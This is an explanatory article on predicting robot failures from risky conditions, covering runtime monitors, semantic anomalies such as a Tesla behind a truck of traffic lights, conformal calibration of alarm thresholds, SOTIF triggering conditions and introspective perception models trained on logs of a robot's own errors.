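# Predicting robot failures in advance from the conditions a robot is in

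## What it means to predict a robot's failure from its situation

Robot failure prediction means warning that a robot is about to fail, early enough for the robot or a person to respond. A robot fails when it does not complete its task or does something unsafe while attempting it. The warning usually comes from a runtime monitor, a separate program that tracks the robot while it works. The robot can then switch to a fallback, a safe behaviour such as stopping or landing somewhere else.

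Predicting a robot's failure from its situation depends on failures having precursors. A risky condition is a feature of the robot's surroundings or state that makes failure more likely and can be observed beforehand, such as fog on a camera lens or a motor that has begun to wear. Engineers can list some risky conditions in advance, but others are so unusual that nobody thinks of them until a robot encounters one. Robots are more vulnerable to unusual conditions now that they rely on neural networks, programs that learn from example data instead of following hand-written rules. These networks often become unreliable in situations unlike those examples.

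### Traffic lights on a truck

In June 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of one such oddity. As the news site Futurism reported in *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, the owner was driving a Model 3 on a highway at upwards of 80 miles per hour with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on, and the car's display showed a continuous stream of traffic lights. A follow-up video showed that the car was behind a truck hauling deactivated traffic lights.

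Accounts of the case differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 533* attributes the display to FSD, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) counts the case as a disengagement, in which the system gives up control. But the Futurism article it cites mentions no disengagement and reports that the car never seemed to brake hard for the lights. On that account, the truck was a risky condition but no failure followed. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, a billboard with a picture of a stop sign did cause a failure, making a Tesla come to a full stop in the middle of the road every time its owner drove past.

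It is hard to say which part of the car was at fault. The recognition software correctly reported traffic lights, and planning software is designed to obey them. Elhafsi and colleagues point out that common driving datasets do not separate working lights from lights a driver should ignore, so training on them does not teach a network to treat the two differently. One could still blame the detector, but only by requiring it to make that distinction.

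In a different Tesla glitch, which Futurism covered in *Lunar Traffic Law*, the software classified the moon as a yellow traffic light. This was a component error, since one part of the system produced a false output, but it caused no system-level failure. The car held a steady 64 miles per hour and drove on through each phantom light. In the billboard case, the detection was defensible, but the system failed because the car stopped in the road.

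In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) distinguish errors in a robot's components from failures of the whole robot. Machine-learning researchers usually study how often a network errs on unfamiliar inputs, but Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should study whether the whole robot stays competent. Their example is a delivery drone whose vision network misses objects it never met in training. Missing a rare bird far away has little effect on the drone, but missing a nearby tree may cause a crash. A monitor that only counts missed objects cannot distinguish the dangerous error from the harmless one.

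Elhafsi and colleagues call cases like the truck and the billboard semantic anomalies, meaning familiar things in an unusual combination that misleads the robot. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) uses nearly the same definition for road scenes. People find these cases trivial, but engineers find them hard to guard against because there are so many possible combinations. A thousand kinds of object make 499,500 possible pairs, and the objects in a pair can relate in different ways, such as a light on a truck or beside it.

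### Unusual scenes, coming failures and failures under way

An anomaly is a situation that differs from the normal data, which are recordings of situations where the robot works reliably. An anomaly need not be dangerous. Researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution" for inputs unlike the data a learned component was trained on. Papers on robot monitoring often treat anomalies and failures as the same thing, which causes much confusion about results.

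Failure prediction estimates whether a particular robot, with its particular software, will fail from its present situation onward. Anomaly detection compares that situation with normal data, regardless of what the robot can do. Failure detection recognises a failure that has already begun, such as a cup slipping out of a gripper, so it can at most limit the damage. A system can also sort failures into types, but only types that engineers have already recorded, so the inspection-robot system in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) combines classification with anomaly detection.

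An unusual scene may be harmless and a familiar-looking one dangerous:

| | The robot copes | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Scene unlike the normal data** | A drone's camera misses a rare bird far away, and the drone flies on safely | A drone lands on its usual pad while burning debris covers it |
| **Scene that looks like the normal data** | A car stops at an ordinary red light | A runway detector misses the runway in an ordinary landing image |

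The row a scene falls in depends partly on what the monitor compares. Semantic anomalies belong in the top row because their combination of elements is unusual, but a monitor that compares only pixels or single objects would place them in the bottom row because they look familiar at that level.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss some of a model's mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) showed this for image classifiers by simulating a detector that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts every other. It paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of out-of-distribution images, which included photographs of other things, degraded images, and images altered to fool a network. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases. The simulated detector did best on photographs of objects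 the classifier had no label for, but even there it missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes in most cases.

The missed mistakes were on familiar images. One of the networks even mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had learned from. The top-left cell of the table also has cases in it. After a moderate change in brightness, the network still labelled about 80% of images correctly, and a strict novelty detector would have rejected those along with the rest. The experiments used still images and no robot, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

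Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. For a car, even that may be incomplete, because the verdict can depend on what the car does. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) note in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* that a car can drive properly or improperly in the same unusual scene. Their monitor works out which action the scene requires and compares it with the car's actual motion, so it can't judge the car's driving until the car has begun to act.

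### How to score unusualness

Most anomaly detectors reduce a situation to a single anomaly score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. There are a few kinds of these scores.

A distance score measures how far the robot's current situation is from a set of stored normal examples. The score can be the distance to the nearest example or to a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the examples (the Mahalanobis distance).

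Reconstruction scores use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and the score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Random network distillation is a similar method that trains one network to match the outputs of a second, random network on normal data. On unfamiliar data, the outputs no longer match well. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), applies random network distillation to learned policies, neural networks that turn a robot's observations directly into actions. It measures novelty in the policy's internal representation, on the reasoning that novelty there is more closely related to failure than novelty in the raw image. It also combines scores over a period of time,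 because a run of strange observations is more likely than a single one to cause errors the policy cannot recover from.

Engineers can compute an uncertainty score by training several networks on the same task and measuring how much they disagree. The networks tend to agree where training data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so disagreement signals an anomaly. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reviews earlier methods that use such ensembles, of both classifiers and generative models. Using a single network's own confidence takes less computation, but Sinha and colleagues noted in 2022 that classification networks often output high confidence for wrong answers on unfamiliar data.

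None of these works especially well on camera images of the billboard. Elhafsi and colleagues observe that a detector that measured its own uncertainty perfectly could still report a stop sign there with justified confidence, because the picture shows one. The relation between the sign and the billboard is strange, so a score needs some representation of relations.

Language offers one way to represent a robot's situation so that a program can compare it with others. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and reason in words. It learns a great deal from that text about how things normally go together, including that traffic lights on a truck are cargo. A vision-language model also takes images or video as input, so it can turn a camera picture into a scene description, a text that lists what the sensors show and how those things relate.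 An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, so that similar items get similar lists. A model can turn "traffic light above a junction" and "traffic lights on the back of a truck" into two embeddings, and a program can then measure how far apart they are.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, build a distance score this way. Before the robot sets out, they compute an embedding $e_i$ for each normal observation and store it. While the robot works, they compute the embedding $e_t$ of the present observation and score it by its closest match in the store:

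$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. The bars mean the length of a list, treated as an arrow. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because of the minus sign, an exact match scores −1 and less familiar scenes score higher.

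Suppose the store holds two normal scenes with embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 4), though real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. A new scene has embedding (4, 3), which has length 5. Its cosine with (1, 0) is 4/5 = 0.8, and its cosine with (3, 4) is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. The score is the negative of the larger cosine, −0.96, so the scene is close to something in the store. Another scene has embedding (−4, 3). Its cosines are −0.8 and (−12 + 12)/25 = 0, so it scores 0. If the alarm threshold is −0.6, the score of each stored scene against the other, only this last scene sets off the alarm.

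The formula does not measure danger, so a parade float and a fallen tree might score alike. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that not all anomalies lead to system-level failures, so they pass each flagged scene to a slower language model that judges whether the robot should intervene.

### How good is a warning?

The detection rate is the share of real anomalies or failures for which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it raises one. Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the failure.

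Detection rate, false-alarm rate and lead time have to be considered together. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every task catches every failure with the longest possible lead time, but it is useless because it also raises an alarm on every success. Some real detectors have a milder form of this problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests five failure detectors on a learned policy under a changed camera. The novelty half of FIPER, used alone, caught every failure and raised alarms earliest, but it also raised an alarm in 78% of successful rollouts (complete attempts at a task). A score based on the spread of the policy's possible actions caught 73% of failures with false alarms in 26% of successes, but its alarms came much later. Novelty was present from the first moments of most rollouts and was a weak predictor of which ones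 would fail.

Error rates also depend on what counts as a case. Elhafsi and colleagues check the scene twice a second. In their tests, a single alarm while an anomaly is in view counts as a detection, but they calculate the false-alarm rate over every individual check without an anomaly. That is a reasonable choice, but it makes the monitor look better than it is. They set two comparison detectors to a false-alarm rate of 5%, which at two checks a second comes to 360 false alarms per hour of driving.

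When failures are rare, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. If one scene in a thousand leads to failure, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous scenes in 100,000, but it would also raise 4,995 alarms over harmless ones. Fewer than 2 alarms in 100 would be correct. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the robot does in response. Slowing down for a second does little harm, but an emergency stop on a highway is itself a hazard.

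Engineers can set the monitor's alarm threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a proven limit, but the proof covers only familiar conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that such a limit does not guarantee that the monitor catches failures or rule out alarms on unfamiliar but successful runs.

The minimum lead time for predicting a failure depends on the robot's speed. At 80 miles per hour, a car travels more than 70 metres in the two seconds a monitor might need to reach a verdict. This is why Sinha and colleagues use a score that is quick to compute before they call the slow language model, and why their planner assumes an upper limit on how long that model takes to answer.

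### The same problem in safety engineering

Car-safety engineers work on the same problem using the term "operational design domain". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) uses the definition from the engineering body SAE, which is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, or require certain road features. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* specifies how to write an operational design domain. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle should detect, while it is operating, when these conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, by handing control to a human driver or otherwise.

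This works for fog, but it would probably have missed the truck, because a clear highway with a truck on it satisfies restrictions of that kind whatever the truck carries. A further difficulty is that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely where they cannot write a full specification, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

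ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), comes closer to the truck example. It deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, and excludes faults covered by the ISO 26262 series. Its central concept is the triggering condition, a condition in a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It does this by activating a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. In an example from *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a car's radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This does no harm on a straight road, but when a slower vehicle is ahead on a curve, the car brakes too late and hits it.

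Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, give the example of an automated car driving behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car can observe the ice only poorly, so it fails to increase its distance. They stress that such an omission counts as hazardous behaviour. They also found that the standard never defines hazardous behaviour, although the definition of a triggering condition depends on the term. They define it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

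In the traffic-light case, the triggering condition is unlit lights carried as cargo, the insufficiency is a rule that treats every detected light as a signal, and the hazardous behaviour would be a stop on the highway. A triggering condition is similar to a risky condition, but it need not be observable beforehand. In the radar example, the radar cannot detect the slow vehicle, but a monitor could raise an alarm for the bend because it is on the map.

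According to the summary of the standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), engineers search for triggering conditions during development and then keep monitoring vehicles in the field. The monitoring matters because the search cannot be complete. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reports that, under the predecessor of ISO 21448, an unknown dangerous scenario may consist of an unknown factor or an unknown combination of known factors. Such a combination is a semantic anomaly.

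Dario and colleagues compared the vocabularies in one experiment. They trained a small network to find the runway in synthetic landing images and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. It erred on 20.2% of them. They gave the network three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain. The second flagged images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. They report results as shares of all images, so the rates below are those shares divided by the share of wrong or correct images.

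| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unusual image | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Random alarms would have been right 20% of the time, so on these ordinary images the design-domain and unusual-image monitors did barely better than chance. The monitor based on the network's behaviour did clearly better, but it missed four in five errors.

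Dario and colleagues then corrupted the images. With the mildest level of added noise, the unusual-image monitor rejected practically every picture. The pictures were unusual, but the network would still have found the runway in 68% of them. They conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too much good input for use in safety-critical systems.

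## What theory guarantees about an alarm threshold

Conformal calibration sets an alarm threshold from recorded scores so that the false-alarm rate has a proven limit. It works with any score, however crude, and needs no model of the robot or its surroundings.

### Calibrating on normal data

An engineer picks a tolerable false-alarm rate δ, records n scores from normal operation and sorts them from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score with rank

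$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

To prove this, we sort the score of a new normal situation together with the 99 recorded scores. If the new situation is the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in positions 96 to 100, which has probability 5 in 100. For other values of n and δ, the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most δ because k is rounded up.

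The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recorded and new scores is equally likely. Independent recordings from the same conditions satisfy this assumption, but recordings made only in summer don't if the robot works in winter. Engineers can also violate it by training the score on the recordings they use for calibration. A network gives unusually low scores to images it was trained on, so the threshold is too low and false alarms exceed the limit. Engineers usually avoid this by training on some of the recordings and calibrating on the rest, a procedure called split conformal prediction, which *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) describes.

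A stricter limit needs more recordings: a 5% limit (δ = 0.05) needs at least 19 scores, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. With fewer, the required rank is larger than n, so no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the only valid monitor never raises an alarm.

The limit also applies only to the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. A threshold calibrated on 99 independent scores has a true false-alarm rate above 5% about 44% of the time, and above 10% about one time in 40. An engineer who calibrates once and installs the monitor cannot know whether its true rate is above the limit.

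The proof does not involve failures, so it does not guarantee that the monitor will detect them. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the calibrated monitor would still raise an alarm in 5% of normal cases, as intended, but it would also raise an alarm in only 5% of failures.

### Calibrating on failures

If engineers have examples of failure, they can use the method to limit misses instead. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for warning systems that predict what will happen next and give the prediction a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car. The calibration uses only situations that turned out to be unsafe. With 29 of these, the monitor can warn unless the new situation scores safer than all 29. By the same counting argument, the probability of missing an unsafe situation is at most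 1 in 30, or about 3.3%.

Luo and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the false-alarm rate when unsafe examples are scarce. Any rule that uses only the ordering of the scores and keeps the miss rate at or below ε with T unsafe examples must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With 9 examples and a 5% limit on misses, the rule raises an alarm in at least half of all safe situations. From 19 examples on, the bound requires no false alarms, and the false-alarm rate depends on how well the score separates safe situations from unsafe ones.

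The method kept the miss rate within the limit on two collections of recorded driving with 50 to 70 unsafe examples, and on one of them the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. On a dataset of simulated robot grasps, a 5% limit on misses led to false alarms on 11% of good grasps, and a 10% limit led to false alarms on 4%. When random noise replaced the score, the miss rate still stayed within the limit, but the monitor raised an alarm on 90 to 95% of good grasps. So if an engineer limits one type of error, a bad score leads to more errors of the other type.

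Unsafe examples are hard to get because each one is a crash or a near miss. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a simulated quadcopter that uses 25 unsafe flights both to build its score and to calibrate it. The lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A competing classifier had to set aside 10 unsafe flights for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%. Adding safe flights reduced false alarms without weakening the guarantee.

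The guarantee limits the chance of missing each unsafe situation separately, so misses may still come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to a driver who will face one collision in a lifetime, but it does matter to a company with a large fleet. They measured the variation in the miss rate over 100 random splits of the driving data and concluded that misses did not cluster much. With a 6% limit, however, the standard deviation was 3.7 percentage points (a variance of 0.0014), so an individual split could easily miss 10% of the unsafe situations.

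In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), Farid, Snyder and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds with high probability for the one dataset an engineer has. In a toy problem with a 5% limit, they showed that conformal calibration met the limit on average, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

Their alternative comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a trained program can do on new cases than on its training cases. They train a neural network to predict failure and treat each rollout as one case, which avoids the problem that successive images depend on each other. With N training rollouts, the true error rate is at most the training error rate plus

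$$\sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where β is the probability that the bound fails, and D measures how far training moved the predictor from its starting point. (Strictly, the bound is for a predictor drawn at random from a trained family.) With 10,000 rollouts and β = 0.01, this penalty is at least 2.2 percentage points. Conformal calibration achieves its weaker guarantee with far less data.

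Luo and colleagues use a general-purpose inequality that requires ln(1/β)/(2ε²) unsafe examples, or about 600 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. A simple threshold needs only 59. Suppose a monitor warns unless a situation scores safer than all 59 recorded unsafe ones. Its true miss rate exceeds 5% only if all 59 came from the 95% of unsafe situations that score least safe, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So an engineer with a ready-made score needs 59 recorded failures for this stronger guarantee, compared with 19 for the weaker one.

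Farid and colleagues also warn against judging a predictor by its total errors. In their toy example, a robot fails when the sum of something it can observe and something it can't exceeds a limit, which happens 12.5% of the time. Whatever the robot observes, success is at least as likely as failure, so the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure, and more data doesn't change this. They therefore derive separate bounds for misses and false alarms and let the engineer weight the two kinds of error.

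They tested this with a small drone that uses depth images to fly between obstacles. It takes about half a second to stop, so the predictor must predict a crash 10 images ahead. (Planners can separately guarantee that a fallback stays reachable, but that doesn't guarantee an alarm.) In one setting, the drone crashed in 25.3% of simulated flights. The theoretical limit on the predictor's total error rate was 12.8%, and the measured rate in simulation was 10.1%. In 15 real flights, there was one false alarm and no missed crashes. In a harder setting, with obstacles hidden behind others, the limit was 15.4% and the simulated rate was 12.5%. Another 15 real flights had two false alarms and no missed crashes. These results are encouraging, but the 30 real flights included only 11 would-be crashes, and a predictor that catches 80% of crashes would catch all 11 about 9% of the time.

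In a second test, a robot arm grasped mugs. With one policy, the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 real attempts, or 13.3%, slightly above its bound of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that differences between simulation and reality and the small number of trials could explain this. The bound was proved for simulated mugs, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

### One check or a whole task

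A 5% limit on false alarms applies to each check separately, so a monitor that checks twice a second can raise 360 false alarms an hour without exceeding it. Over a 30-second task with 60 checks, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, if the checks were independent. Successive checks resemble each other, so the actual probability is lower, but it may still be far above 5%.

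Mahato and Ren (2026) encountered this problem in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, which studies OpenVLA, a learned policy that takes images and written instructions. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of individual scores from runs with unaltered images. Their best monitor was in alarm for only 2.6% of the steps in those runs, yet it raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt, each of which an operator would have had to respond to.

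Engineers can limit false alarms per task by calibrating the threshold on the highest score from each successful rollout. If a new rollout's highest score stays below the threshold, all its scores do, so the false-alarm limit δ covers the whole rollout.

A constant threshold set from maximum scores can miss abnormal behavior because scores normally rise and fall during a task. Suppose a score is typically 2 while an arm approaches a cup and 10 while it grips. The maxima come from the grip, so the threshold might be 13 throughout, and an unusually high score of 9 during the approach would not raise an alarm.

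A time-varying band solves this. Engineers divide the successful rollouts into two groups and use one group to compute the average score μ(t) at each moment t. For each rollout in the other group, they find its largest departure from that average at any moment, divided by a scale s(t) that allows more room where scores normally vary more. Each rollout again yields one number. They calibrate on these numbers in the usual way to get a value c, and the threshold becomes

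$$\gamma(t) = \mu(t) + c \, s(t)$$

A new successful rollout crosses this line only if its largest departure exceeds c, which happens with probability at most δ. If c·s(t) is 3 throughout, the thresholds in the example are 5 during the approach and 13 during the grip, so the score of 9 sets off an alarm.

FIPER uses such bands. The proof in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* also covers a monitor that raises an alarm only when two scores pass their thresholds at once, because both can't pass together more often than either one passes. If either score can trigger the alarm, a 5% false-alarm limit on each only guarantees a combined rate of at most 10%. Calibrating each moment separately looks similar to using a band but loses the guarantee for the whole task.

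### Rare hazards

If 1 scene in 1,000 is hazardous, a monitor that detects 90% of hazardous scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe ones is correct in fewer than 2 of every 100 alarms. If only 1 scene in 10,000 is hazardous, 100,000 scenes contain about 10 hazards. The same monitor catches about 9 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 560 is correct.

Better detection barely helps, since catching all 10 hazards would make it 1 in 500. The false-alarm rate has to come down, and conformal calibration then needs many more normal recordings:

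| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 scenes | Share of alarms that are real | Fewest normal recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1 in 560 | 19 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 112 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 12 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 2 | 9,999 |

Passing flagged scenes to a slower check, as Sinha and colleagues do, also helps. If the slower check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 8 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so about 1 in 7 alarms is then real. This assumes the slower check doesn't make the same mistakes as the fast one.

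Counting total errors is especially misleading here. A monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong about only 0.01% of these scenes.

### Can a detector learn from normal data alone?

Conformal calibration can limit false alarms because normal data are available. Detecting anomalies is harder because the training data usually contain none. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when such detection is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough normal examples, performs as close as desired to the best detector in its class for every combination of normal and anomalous data in a specified set.

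They proved that, with no restriction on the possibilities, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial class of detectors, because normal and unusual scenes can overlap. Suppose half of the normal scenes and half of the unusual ones look exactly alike, and a share α of all scenes is unusual. A detector that accepts the ambiguous scenes has an error rate of α/2, and one that flags them has an error rate of (1 − α)/2. Accepting them is therefore better when α is below one half, and flagging them is better when it is above. Normal examples contain no information about α, so an algorithm that sees only those examples can't tell which choice is better and will choose wrongly for some values of α.

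In failure prediction, the observations that precede failures often overlap with those that precede successes. For example, a drone in front of an obstacle may see the same image whether or not there is another obstacle behind it.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be impossible even when normal and unusual data don't overlap. Under mild further conditions, detection is unlearnable for a class of detectors with limited flexibility if the unusual data may lie anywhere the normal data don't. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show which gaps contain other normal scenes. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives similar results for detectors that only rank scenes by how unusual they are, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing the threshold badly.

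These are worst-case results, and both papers also prove positive ones. For instance, detection is learnable when the unusual images differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result by showing that a lack of overlap is not enough even if the detector can take any form and the algorithm can use any number of examples. But detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates normal from unusual data. Any scene closer than that distance to a recorded normal scene must be normal, so the detector accepts it and flags everything else. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the recordings fill in the normal region. This gives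 a theoretical justification for the nearest-example distance score. If the normal region also has a limited size, the number of examples needed has an upper bound, but that number can be enormous. Filling a region ten times as wide as the minimum distance takes about 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

For robots, the main question is whether such a gap exists. A camera image of a truck carrying traffic lights may be very similar to one of an ordinary truck near a junction. Turning the scenes into text or embeddings might put a gap between them, which is a reason to try language models, but no theorem guarantees it. Even a gap between normal and unusual scenes wouldn't separate the harmless unusual scenes from the dangerous ones.

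### Dependence and drift

Successive moments of a robot's day depend on each other, so exchangeability fails. Split conformal prediction often works on such data anyway, and Barber and Pananjady study why. They cut a series in two, swap the pieces and measure how much this changes the series' distribution. They leave out some observations at the cut, because dependence usually fades with time. Their "switch coefficient" is the average change over all possible cuts. It is zero for exchangeable data, and it bounds how far the error rate can rise above its target.

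In a simulated series where each value depended on the previous t values, the excess error was roughly proportional to t/n, where n is the number of calibration scores. An earlier bound was of order √(t/n). With dependence over 10 checks and 1,000 calibration scores, the excess error would be on the order of 1 percentage point under the first scaling and the bound on the order of 10 percentage points. The result requires that conditions stay statistically the same over time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) similarly finds that standard calibration stays approximately valid when conditions are steady and dependence is weak.

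Very long-lasting dependence is more troublesome. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, studied how much the observed error rate varies around its target. Under strong dependence, this variation may not follow a bell curve. An operator who counts 8% false alarms in a week from a threshold set for 5% can't tell whether the threshold is wrong without accounting for this variation.

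Another difficulty is that a monitor acts whenever something looks odd, so the timing of its actions depends on the data. According to *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), earlier work on guarantees for a particular calibration set concerns a single point in time, so it is unsuitable for continuous streams. Bands that cover a whole rollout avoid this problem for tasks with a clear beginning and end, but a car on patrol all day has no natural rollout.

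Drift, a change in the conditions themselves, does more harm than dependence. Suppose 80% of the calibration scenes are dry and 20% are rainy, and a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate produces false alarms in 2% of dry scenes and 17% of rainy ones. If it then rains half the time, the overall rate rises to 9.5%, because the 5% rate was valid only for the calibration mix of dry and rainy scenes.

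*Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) reviews two remedies. The first reweights the calibration scores. In this example, each rainy scene would count 2.5 times and each dry one 0.625 times, which restores the limit if the new share of rain is known. Barber and Pananjady note that reweighting requires knowing the shift or the dependence, information that is typically unavailable. The second remedy raises the limit by the statistical distance between the old and new conditions. That distance is 30 percentage points here, so the limit would rise from 5% to 35%, which is correct but useless.

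Other methods adjust the threshold during operation, according to how often it has recently been wrong. But a robot that stops at every alarm gets no data on which alarms were false. Farid and colleagues had to fly the drone again without the predictor to see whether it would have crashed.

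## Field robots trained on logs of their own errors

An alarm threshold is useful only if the underlying score relates to failure, and one way to get such a score is to learn it from a robot's past errors. In introspective perception, engineers record where a robot's vision system made errors and train a second model to predict such errors from the raw image alone. They can train this model without knowing how the vision system works, and it can flag an image before the vision system processes it.

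An introspection model learns which images a particular vision system gets wrong, so it can flag familiar scenes that an anomaly detector would miss, such as glare on a floor the robot crosses every day. Some roboticists use "introspection" differently. In *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020) apply it to networks that accurately estimate their own probability of failure.

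### Where the labels come from

Training requires many examples of errors, and labeling them by hand would take far too long. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes two ways to label them automatically.

One way to label a vision system's errors is to compare its output with that of a better sensor. Rabiee and Biswas fitted a wheeled robot with two ordinary cameras, which estimate depth from the difference between their views, and a separate depth camera. Where the two depth estimates disagree by more than a set amount, a program labels that patch of the image as an error and records whether the vision system missed an obstacle or reported one that wasn't there. The model trained on these labels uses only the ordinary cameras, so only a few robots in a fleet need the better sensor. Because the labelling happens after the drive, a slow but accurate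 program can also take the place of the better sensor.

The other way uses consistency over time. In visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), a robot tracks recognisable points from image to image, mapping them while it works out its own position. Its estimate of where a point lies improves as it sees the point from more places. A program can then calculate where the point should appear in an image, and the label is the distance from there to where the vision system placed it. Rabiee and Biswas kept only labels from stretches where the estimated camera movement agreed with a laser scanner, so their version still relied on a second sensor.

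Humt and colleagues note that learned failure predictors need extensive data from conditions in which vision fails. Rabiee and Biswas reduce this need by learning from small errors, which are much more common than crashes. For example, their robot often misplaced points on its own moving shadow. This did no harm while enough other points were in view, but the robot lost track of its position when most of the points lay on the shadow.

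### The forest drone

In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to a small drone that flew through dense forest using one forward-facing camera. The drone's vision system estimated depth from successive images, and its planner used these estimates to choose among 78 candidate paths, each 5 metres long.

To collect training data, the researchers added a pair of stereo cameras and ran the stereo and single-camera systems during the same flights. For each image, they calculated the share of candidate paths that the single-camera system correctly classed as clear or blocked, treating the stereo result as the truth. A wrong distance did not count as an error if it left every path's classification unchanged. The dataset contained 60,000 images from several places in summer and winter, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One neural network processed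 the image and another the motion between successive images. A simpler model turned their output into a failure score between 0 and 1.

Daftry and colleagues compared this score with the depth estimator's own uncertainty. They discarded the images that each method rated least reliable and measured the average depth error on the rest. Suppose nine images have an error of 1 metre and one has an error of 11 metres, so the average is 2 metres. A perfect method discards the bad image first, which lowers the average to 1 metre, while random discarding leaves it at about 2. The learned score lowered the error more than the estimator's own uncertainty did, both for this estimator and for two others. For the least accurate of the three, the estimator's own uncertainty was little better than discarding images at random. Daftry and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't state the size of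 the gain.

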